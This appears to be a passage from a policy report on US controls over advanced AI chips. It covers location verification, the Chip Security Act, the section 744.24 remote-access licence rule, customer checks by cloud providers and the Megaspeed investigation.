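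Someone could evade the test by having a nearby device answer with the chip's own key, or by tampering with the landmark. Faster cables can bring a reply closer to the physical limit but not past it, so they mainly threaten systems that set their threshold by typical internet speeds. To reduce the dependence on keys, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware. The method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

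The system also needs chips that are switched on and connected. It does not flag servers in transit, because they are not due to reply yet. For some shipments, US authorities have filled this gap by hiding ordinary tracking devices among the goods, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

### From a prototype to Nvidia's own tool

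Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of location verification on Nvidia's H100, using Google's cloud servers as reference points, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it was building optional software that estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the company planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support older ones.

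The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which collects data on the chips and sends it to an Nvidia-run service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the program works on the H100's generation but offers cryptographic attestation only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This makes the product less useful for Merbau's H100s, because Nvidia would have to rely more on what the customer's own server reports.

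On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, firms like Merbau that specialise in renting out AI chips. Customers could use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date or list of chip models, and has not said what will happen to firms that refuse. Until Nvidia settles these points, the requirement is hard to tell apart from a strong recommendation.

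The technology itself is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the software work at under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about $25,000 per server. Spread over a million chips that each sell for tens of thousands of dollars, the top figure is $12.50 per chip per year. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, puts the cost of setting up a software-only scheme and running it for several years at less than $1 million. That total can't include a dedicated network as large as the one Avellar and Grunewald describe, though renting existing cloud servers might bring the cost down. Neither estimate includes the cost of staff to follow up on alarms.

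### What CSET found

The most thorough comparison of the methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in requests, inventory software and satellite positioning all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

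Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, rate return requests as highly effective. CSET's stricter view seems right if embassy staff only read serial numbers, since they could accept a relabelled chip. Giving them a test server to run attestation on would probably resolve most of that concern.

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios under varying conditions, comparing how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not beat signal timing in any of them. This is a strong result on cost, but the simulation counted only diverted chips. It left out other things an inspector might find, such as learning from staff that a new tenant had moved in.

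The researchers expect signal timing to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they still recommend inspections to investigate those leads. They also warn that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's limits. At best it locates a chip to within about 20 miles, according to a CSET figure reported by Voltgrid News, so it can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Feldgoise thinks it's impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter.

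CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose their own method for a trial period, then decide whether to mandate one. A single body should know where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales, and report any chip that is somewhere else. A third party certified by BIS should run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's arrangement does not meet that last condition, because Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the service that checks them. It may be the quickest way to start, but BIS should not rely on it for long.

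### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.

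A mechanism can work without a signal. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lists software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, points out in its defence of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, that audits would suit data centres with no internet connection. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an operator could prepare for each audit. The objection is fair, but the Commerce Department could fix this by writing rules that require audits at short notice.

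Supporters disagree about who would choose the method. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, companies would choose, but the department could require a second mechanism. Rehman thinks the department would choose. Because the department must impose the requirement under the bill, it could at least limit the options.

The department would also have to write rules for reporting unapproved movements of chips and changes of end user. These rules may be more useful for tracking buyers than the location check, because the end user can change without the chips moving. The rules could still miss a takeover like Merbau's, in which the company using the chips stays the same and only its owner changes. The department could waive some requirements if they risked harming American competitiveness.

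The bill is not yet law. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. If the president signs it this month, the deadline for the chip requirement will fall in December 2027. Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, plans to propose something stricter next year. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) describes a system in which operators would need licences for advanced chips and each chip would verify its licence before going online.

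### The industry's objections

Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that the bill would require entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fool it, according to former staff members who spoke to Semafor, as relayed by Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on this.

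Nvidia has since shown that the software is feasible by shipping it. It's less clear whether the system is ready for every exported chip, because older models lack full support and 100,000 chips are a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Nvidia is right that any system can be fooled, but a smuggler would have to steal keys or keep chips permanently offline, which smugglers don't have to do today.

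False alarms could be a bigger nuisance. If BIS checked 100,000 chips every day and 0.1% of compliant chips failed, it would get about 100 false alarms a day. Flagging a chip only after it failed three days in a row would remove nearly all of them if the failures were independent, but they often aren't. One broken cable can make every chip in a hall fail for a week. Officials should count such an outage as one event and call the operator before sending anyone.

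Nvidia's lobbyists also warned that location tracking would create security weaknesses, and its chief security officer wrote that back doors and kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, would be a gift to hackers. Timing a signal requires neither a back door nor a kill switch and, as Transformer notes, does not expose the data a chip is processing. The CAIS Action Fund says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* them.

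Any monitoring software can have flaws. In October 2026 the security firm Lava disclosed a flaw that let outsiders crash a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool without logging in. Lava also found that many operators had left the tool open to the internet, revealing exactly which chips they ran. The tool was not built to verify location, but the episode supports a narrow version of Nvidia's warning. A location check should use as little software as possible, collect no more than it needs, and allow outside researchers to test it.

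### Location is not ownership

A chip can stay in the same rack while its owner, its owner's parent company and all its users change. The servers still in Merbau's hall would keep replying within 5 milliseconds after the resale, the takeover and the new rental, and cameras, walkthroughs and return requests wouldn't reveal these changes either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or could be part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China.

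The article treats this as an objection to tracking chips at all, which goes too far because smugglers do move chips. But it does mean that a successful check should update only the location and check date in a registry record. If a seller treated the check as a new clearance of the customer, daily checks could make outdated ownership records look current.

Failed checks can be more useful than passed ones for finding out about ownership, because chips often move after a sale. After a failure, the inspector should therefore ask who holds the chips now as well as where they are.

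| What the check finds | Possible innocent cause | First step | If that does not explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip stops replying | A fault or repair | Ask the operator for the depot's receipt | Request the return of that chip |
| Forty servers stop replying in the same week | A power or network failure, or a lawful sale | Ask the holder who has them, and search for its current owners | Visit within days |
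| Replies become too slow for the site | Congestion or a new network route | Repeat the test from other landmarks | Hold a video walkthrough, then visit |
| A chip replies quickly to a landmark near another city | A move that nobody reported | Find out who owns and operates the new site | Visit the new site and refer the case to investigators |

In Merbau's case, the second row would apply within days of the shipment to Hong Kong. A call to the operator would establish that the hall still had power and a working network. Merbau would then have to produce 40 servers or name their new holder, and a visiting inspector would know which racks to look at. A change of ownership should also trigger a location check. If a company search shows a new parent in Shenzhen, BIS should ask for the check that day, before the new owner has time to move the hardware.

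A remote finding alone may not identify anyone. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that Lava found 32 of Nvidia's banned B300 chips through monitoring pages whose internet addresses appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that traffic can pass through China while the hardware sits elsewhere, and that the finding did not establish a violation. But the pages did reveal each chip's unique identifier. If a registry had linked those identifiers to serial numbers and holders, BIS could have asked the last recorded holder to produce the 32 chips.

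## Rechecking the customers who rent computing power

In the last of the four changes at Merbau Cloud, an AI developer in Beijing rents the remaining 55 servers through a broker. Everything the reseller recorded about Merbau could still be true, because the reseller checked who was buying the chips, not who would log in to them.

For several years, renting was the easiest lawful way for a Chinese company to use chips it could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips as US controls on China tightened. New data centres there supplied computing power to customers in China. A seller that checked these data centres carefully could have found that the firms and buildings were genuine, and had no reason to refuse the order.

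The provider, the firm that rents out the chips, is better placed to check customers than a chip seller that has already been paid, because it bills them every month and can cut off any who stop answering questions. The provider may also operate the data centre or, like Merbau, lease space in someone else's.

### Identifying a customer at sign-up and afterwards

A small cloud customer may need little more than an email address and a payment card to rent chips. This is mostly harmless, since somebody who rents eight chips for a weekend cannot train a large model. A serious developer needs hundreds of chips for weeks. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s would cost about $1.1 million a month, and a provider would normally negotiate a contract for that much capacity. The provider can therefore reserve detailed checks for a fairly short list of customers, as long as it first groups accounts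 that share an owner, payer or administrator.

For each customer on that list, the provider needs the company number, the beneficial owners, the headquarters of the ultimate parent and the intended use. It should also ask whether the customer will resell the capacity or use it on someone else's behalf. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) frames this as a question of who ultimately benefits from the computing. Merbau's broker would have to name the Beijing developer or lie, and a lie in a signed contract would at least give investigators some evidence.

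After sign-up, the provider can repeat the ownership search every quarter and make an extra check when something changes, such as when a new company starts paying the bills, a customer asks for five times its usual capacity, or new administrators appear with addresses at a different firm.

The country a customer logs in from doesn't prove where its staff are, because anyone can route a connection through a computer in another country. Even the staff's true location doesn't establish where the company is headquartered, since a Beijing company may employ engineers in Singapore and a French company may employ them in Shanghai.

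### The data-centre control

Section 744.24 of the US export regulations, in force since 19 November 2026, gives sellers and data centres a legal reason to make such checks. BIS (2026) announced that it would stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by computing remotely in third countries. BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing it.

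The section requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, when four conditions are met:

1. The chips are destined for a data centre outside the United States.
2. The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million TPP.
3. The access is to or for companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
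4. The party making the transaction has "knowledge" of this.

The embargo list has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt, although those companies may be excused from the separate licence for shipments to five high-risk countries.

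The limit converts directly into a number of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

A data centre can therefore give covered companies access to at most 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. The number is smaller for newer hardware, according to these figures from National Law Review.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Most units within the limit | First number over it |
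|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 3 | 4 |

This limit is low by industry standards. The 95 servers needed to hold 758 H100s draw about one megawatt before cooling, whereas BIS told exporters in its 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

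The limit applies to the combined total rented by all the covered companies at a data centre. If two unrelated Chinese firms rent 400 H100s each, the total of 800 puts the data centre over the limit. A customer also cannot avoid the limit by splitting its order among its subsidiaries, provided that the data centre knows who owns them.

Merbau's remaining 440 chips are within the limit, so the Beijing developer could rent all of them without triggering section 744.24, even though the section addresses this kind of change of customer. An older control may still apply to Merbau, because BIS now says it covers some rentals of any size.

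The limit applies to speed, so it only loosely restricts how much computing a customer can do over time. At 40% of their rated speed, 757 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, close to the 10^25 that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest as a first ceiling for a training run. A Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s for a single day would far exceed the limit but perform less than a fiftieth as many operations.

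### Linked sites and indirect customers

The section counts linked data centres together, and a digital link is enough. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the wording, which covers data centres whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

The definition is less clear when the customer links the data centres. A developer could rent 500 chips from each of two unrelated operators and use its own software to train one model on both sets. The operators do not share resources or balance workloads with each other, and might not know of each other's involvement. The definition seems to be about how the data centres run their networks, so these two would probably count as separate. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle the question in the final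 rule.

The words "to or for" are meant to cover customers who hide behind an intermediary. Holland & Knight cites BIS's explanation that the control covers a customer with no Chinese ownership if it trains AI models for a covered company, helps train them, or provides models to one. A Singapore contractor that rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shenzhen would be an obvious case.

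The last of those three activities could cover much more. Many AI companies sell access to their finished models, and some of their customers have Chinese parent companies. Read literally, BIS's explanation could make a developer's entire fleet at a foreign site count towards the limit because one Chinese-owned firm subscribes to the developer's chatbot. BIS probably did not intend that result, but an exporter has to decide whether to rely on that assumption.

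### What a chip seller has to find out

Under Note 3 to the section, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer. National Law Review explains that BIS added this requirement to stop customers from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

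The licence requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but the checks under Note 3 must cover any ownership or control. If a Malaysian AI firm with a Malaysian parent has a Chinese investor with 10% of its shares, the data centre has to find the investor, and the exporter then has to decide whether the stake matters. Holland & Knight think BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes companies owned or controlled from a covered country as covered outright. A cautious seller will treat a controlling investor as covered and ask more questions about a small one.

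The strongest part of the control is the presumption of knowledge that applies when a data centre cannot or will not share enough information, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Under the ordinary standard, a seller that heard nothing worrying could usually go ahead. Now missing information can stop the sale, so an operator that wants more chips has to be able to say who uses the ones it has.

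The presumption will be hard on some honest operators. An operator that leases space to tenants with their own servers may have no contract with the people who use those servers, and customers may have a contractual or legal right to keep their records confidential. The operator could ask each tenant to certify that it has checked its own customers, but the seller would then be relying on a certificate from a company it had never dealt with.

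When a shipment needs no licence, the seller must still notify the recipient that anyone who uses the chips to give covered companies more than 12 million TPP must obtain one. National Law Review (2026) adds that the notice must tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. A seller should give this notice in writing and keep the signed receipt, because a recipient that has acknowledged it cannot easily claim not to have known the rule.

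### When the customer changes later

A new rental can count as an in-country transfer even if nobody touches the hardware. Suppose Merbau still had its original 1,000 H100s and rented 700 of them to the Beijing developer. Merbau would need no licence under section 744.24. If the developer then asked for another 58, Merbau would need a licence before switching them on, even if the chips had arrived years earlier and, as Morrison Foerster confirm, even if Merbau had taken no part in the original sale.

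An operator therefore has to track a running total rather than approve each customer once. The total can change without a new contract. If a Chinese company takes over a customer that already rents 100 chips, those 100 start to count, and an operator with 700 chips already rented to covered companies would go over the limit. A sensible operator would set itself a lower limit, such as 600 chips, and recheck every large customer's ownership before going above it.

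Data centres that already served covered companies on a large scale got a transition period. They must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

WilmerHale find two further problems. The provision applies to data centres that supply "significant" computing power but does not define "significant", although BIS appears to mean the 12 million limit. It also does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. An operator whose chips were installed long ago and whose customers have not changed might reasonably ask which export, re-export or transfer the licence would cover.

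The control has one exception, for data centres that use the chips only to provide computing for commercial recommender systems. These programs choose which products, videos or posts to show a user. The system may not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

The exception will be hard to check. The same H100s can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and an invoice for 2,000 chips looks the same in either case. An auditor would have to examine the jobs the customer runs, or at least the traffic between chips, since training a large model usually keeps many chips exchanging data for weeks. A report filed only at the start would not reveal a later switch from ranking videos to training a model.

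### Measuring how much each customer used

An operator can work out roughly how much computing a customer received by multiplying four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. With the same figures for the H100 as before, 10^15 operations per second and 40%, the Beijing developer would receive this much from Merbau's 440 chips in 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

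440 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2.592 × 10^6 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 operations

At that rate it would take about 22 months to reach 10^25.

The auditor then compares the estimate with the bills. In 30 days, 440 chips can supply 440 × 720 = 316,800 chip-hours. Suppose the scheduling software, which assigns jobs to chips, shows that all 440 were busy throughout the month, but Merbau billed the broker for only 250,000 chip-hours and had no other customers. The other 66,800 chip-hours, equal to about 93 chips running all month, were not billed to anyone.

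Merbau may have an innocent explanation, such as a free trial, a refund after a fault, or tests by its own engineers. It may also have a customer who pays another company. The auditor can ask which account submitted the jobs, and check the rack's power logs in case someone has edited the scheduling records. Busy chips draw much more power than idle ones, so the logs should show whether a rack recorded as idle for a week was in use.

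Such an audit can measure chip-hours much more reliably than operations. An operator can count how long each chip was assigned to a customer, but the number of operations also depends on utilisation, which varies with the customer's software, and the operator often cannot see that software. Merbau's customer would have received 2.9 × 10^23 operations at 25% utilisation and twice as many at 50%. Auditors should therefore record chip-hours and calculate a range of operations from them.

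Section 744.24 only requires the operator to know how many chips its covered customers can use at once, so the operator doesn't need this calculation. Idle chips count the same as busy ones. An agreement that limited the size of training runs would need the full calculation, because a developer could complete a large run under any speed limit by taking longer.

### Customers who use several providers

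Suppose a developer in Beijing wants 3,000 H100s and rents 600 from each of five unconnected operators in five countries. Each operator checks the developer honestly, finds that its headquarters are in Beijing, and counts 9.5 million TPP, which is within the limit. The developer now has access to 47.5 million TPP, about four times the limit, but nobody has broken the rule because the limit in section 744.24 applies to the total a data centre provides, not the total a customer receives.

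The slow links between sites would still hold back a single large training run, but they would matter much less if the developer ran five separate experiments or answered questions from users of a finished model.

A reseller makes the count unreliable in a different way. If a Singapore cloud firm rents 3,000 chips from one operator and divides them among ten customers, the operator's records show one customer in Singapore, even if five of the ten are fronts for the same company in Beijing. In this case, somebody has broken the rule if the chips serving that company exceed the limit, but the operator will learn of it only if the reseller passes on its customers' names and somebody checks who owns those customers.

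Providers could close part of this gap by sharing information. Each would send a central body the company number of every large customer's ultimate parent and the largest number of chips the customer had rented that month. The body would add up the entries by parent rather than by account name, because the developer could easily open its five accounts through five subsidiaries. Resellers would have to report too, and the body would need to subtract their customers' chips from the operators' figures to avoid counting the same chip twice.

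For the developer with five providers, this would produce a single line showing 3,000 chips. BIS could not treat the total as a violation, but it could respond by writing to the firms that supply the five operators. WilmerHale notes that the November rule lets BIS tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence for particular recipients or destinations.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would permit a weaker kind of sharing. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such reports depend on a provider noticing something odd, and a customer who rents 600 chips and pays on time gives none of the five operators a reason for suspicion. Detecting the pattern would require routine reports of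 totals.

### Clouds inside the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The Beijing developer could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it. The US government once proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, though for other reasons.

The proposal began with a January 2021 executive order about hackers who rented American servers to launch attacks. The order required the Commerce Department to write identification and recordkeeping rules for cloud providers, and to consider restrictions on foreign users who abused their services, according to LexBlog. The department published a draft on 29 January 2024. By then the proposal had a second purpose, which was to find out whether foreigners were using US data centres to train AI models, according to Akin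 Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024).

Each provider would have had to run a written customer identification programme. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that the programme had to set out how the provider would collect, verify and store customers' details, and that the provider had to describe it to the department. The provider first had to establish whether each customer was American or foreign. If the customer was a company, the provider also had to verify its beneficial owners. National Law Review says the draft defined a beneficial owner as anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it.

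The draft would have been useful for rechecking because it covered current customers as well as new ones, and because it extended to foreign resellers. *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) notes that the draft would have required more customer information than many providers then collected. The American provider would also have had to make sure that a broker like Merbau's identified its own customers in the same way.

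The draft would have produced a list of who was renting chips, which a later restriction could have used. It would not have stopped a company from renting chips just because it was Chinese.

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that was the basis for the draft's model-training part, but not the 2021 order, which he had signed. When Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced their bill in June 2026, they still described rentals from US-based clouds as a gap in the controls. An operator in Johor that wants more American chips must show who its customers are, but an operator in Virginia has no matching duty under the new section.

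### Screening conditions on sales to China

The United States has also tried to make Chinese buyers check their own remote users. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include limits meant to protect American supply. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States.

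Two of the conditions concern renting. The final recipient of the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also list in the application the remote users with ties to any of eight named destinations. BIS would therefore know who was expected to log in, which it does not know about most chips sold elsewhere.

The conditions do much less to keep that list current. The recipient is a company in China that runs the checks itself, and BIS cannot inspect it without the Chinese government's cooperation. If the recipient rented its H200s to a new customer a year later, BIS would most likely hear of it from the recipient or not at all. BIS's only real sanction is to refuse the next licence.

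That sanction has little force now. Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland. A Chinese buyer that expects no further shipments loses nothing by ignoring the conditions, and there is almost no experience of how a buyer that did expect more would behave.

### Whether BIS may regulate remote access

For 17 years, BIS's published position was that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500. BIS reasoned that a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). The customer receives only the results of a calculation.

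BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS gets its powers. It has some support in both parties but had not become law when BIS issued the rule. It is not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defence package. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

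Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new statute if it already had the power. In BIS's favour, agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have, because a clear statute is easier to defend. BIS can also argue that section 744.24 requires a licence for moving chips to a particular end use and does not regulate a service. BIS has long controlled goods according to their end use, and it describes the new control in the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

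That answer is persuasive for only some parts of the section. When a seller ships 2,000 H100s to a data centre that it knows will rent them to a Chinese developer, there is an export and BIS is attaching a condition to it. When Merbau gives a customer another 58 chips, BIS has to rely on its definition of an in-country transfer, and the only change is who may log in. That looks much more like regulating the service. The answer is even less persuasive for the 90-day deadline, which applies to operators who may not have changed anything.

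A court might not decide the question for a long time, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual procedure by which companies challenge a federal rule. The question may first reach a court when BIS tries to penalise someone. Until then, most operators will probably comply, because BIS can cut off their supply of chips without going to court.

Passing the Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority over future rentals. The Act would be worth passing even if BIS already has that authority, because an operator with a plausible legal argument against it is less likely to hand over its customer records.

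### The claim about past rentals

BIS also says that many earlier rentals were illegal. Since 17 November 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another covered country. Most companies understood this to cover only chips that a Chinese company received. In the November 2026 rule, BIS says that the provision "is not, and has never been" limited in that way. In its view, an exporter also sent chips *for* a Chinese company if that company remotely used more than half of the data centre's capacity. BIS advises companies that broke the provision under this reading to report themselves.

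This reading has no minimum size, so it could apply to Merbau even though its 440 chips are well within the 12 million limit. The Beijing developer uses all of them, but Merbau leases only one hall in a larger building. If the "data center" is the whole building, the developer's share may be far below half. The descriptions of the rule by Holland & Knight and WilmerHale do not resolve this question, which could decide whether a rental by a firm like Merbau needs a licence.

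The wording partly supports BIS's reading. "For" is broader than "to", and a data centre built mainly to serve one Chinese customer is, in an ordinary sense, built for that customer. But the example BIS published in the older text is "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" located in a third country, which describes a Chinese company that holds the chips rather than one that rents them. An example does not limit a rule to similar cases, but a reader in 2024 would have had little reason to expect BIS's current reading.

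BIS's conduct weakens its claim. It did not withdraw the 2009 and 2014 opinions before the rule, and it took no action against large rentals in Southeast Asia while the press reported on them. When it confirmed in May 2026 that the headquarters requirement still applied, it gave a temporary reprieve to genuine data centre operators that were already using such chips, according to Mondaq. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as a retroactive ban. A penalty for a rental that ended before November 2026 would be hard to justify unless the company had concealed something, for instance by disguising a purchase of chips for a Chinese firm as a rental.

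The claim may also undermine the new customer checks. An operator that gives a chip seller its customer records from 2025 could be handing over evidence that it broke the law as BIS reads it. Its lawyers may advise it to share as little as possible, although there is now a presumption against the sale if it refuses. BIS could avoid this by promising not to penalise past rentals that an operator discloses in full before the February deadline. It would give up some doubtful cases in return for its first reliable list of who has been renting the chips.

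## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a real company in the same business as the fictional Merbau Cloud. It has its registered office in Singapore, keeps most of its Nvidia chips in rented halls in Malaysia and Indonesia, and rents them to customers that include the Chinese technology group Alibaba. By late 2025 it was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Since September 2024, US officials, Singapore's police, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia have visited its premises or questioned its staff. Nobody has published a full count of its chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has not been charged with a crime.

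### A new owner and a quick approval

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to filings Reuters examined for Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that it was the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include the Chinese central government. 7Road split it off in 2023, and it took the name Megaspeed that March.

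Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, became Megaspeed's owner in November 2023. Financial Express' *What is Megaspeed?* reports that Nvidia appointed the company an official cloud partner four days later. Bloomberg reports that the appointment came four days after the company was created, which is hard to reconcile with the filings.

Nvidia says its compliance team found that Megaspeed's owner was a company headquartered outside China, "with no China shareholders". The filings support that, since they show a Singapore holding company with Tan behind it. They are much less useful for establishing who ran the business. According to the filings, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang) was removed as managing director in November 2023, yet US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. Singapore's police have since warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that understated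 her role, according to Mint. The Home Affairs Ministry describes her as a former chairperson and one of the company's key controllers.

A visit to the head office might have raised doubts sooner. The New York Times found two employees there in 2025. One, a human resources manager, said that most of the directors were based in China and seldom came to Singapore. Under the headquarters test, where the directors are based matters more than Tan's nationality.

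### Buying through a subsidiary

In 2023, Megaspeed had no revenue and $33 million in assets. A year later, its assets were $3 billion. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received its first large shipments in late June 2024, bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology within three months, and bought roughly another $1 billion over the next nine months.

Most of it came from Aivres, the American subsidiary of the blacklisted server maker Inspur. There was therefore at least one seller between Nvidia and the buyer. As the exporter, Aivres was responsible for checking Speedmatrix, but its own parent company could not lawfully buy the chips. Reporters who went to Speedmatrix's address on the shipping records found a dilapidated shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign.

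In 2024 Speedmatrix borrowed from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and pledged its entire business as collateral, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*. A search for shareholders would have missed this link, so the lender needed checking too. Corporate filings record Apex's claim. The loan could have given Alibaba access to more than $2 billion of assets if Speedmatrix defaulted, but it does not prove that Alibaba controlled the company.

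### Unopened boxes

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia, because the agency had become suspicious of how much the company was buying. Some of the Nvidia hardware was still in its boxes. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that this worried officials, because boxed hardware could be shipped elsewhere after the visit. However, a data centre that is still being fitted out would also have hardware in boxes.

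US officials suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. They shared their concerns with Nvidia and the authorities in Singapore and Malaysia. The New York Times does not mention a return visit that autumn to check whether the boxed servers had been installed.

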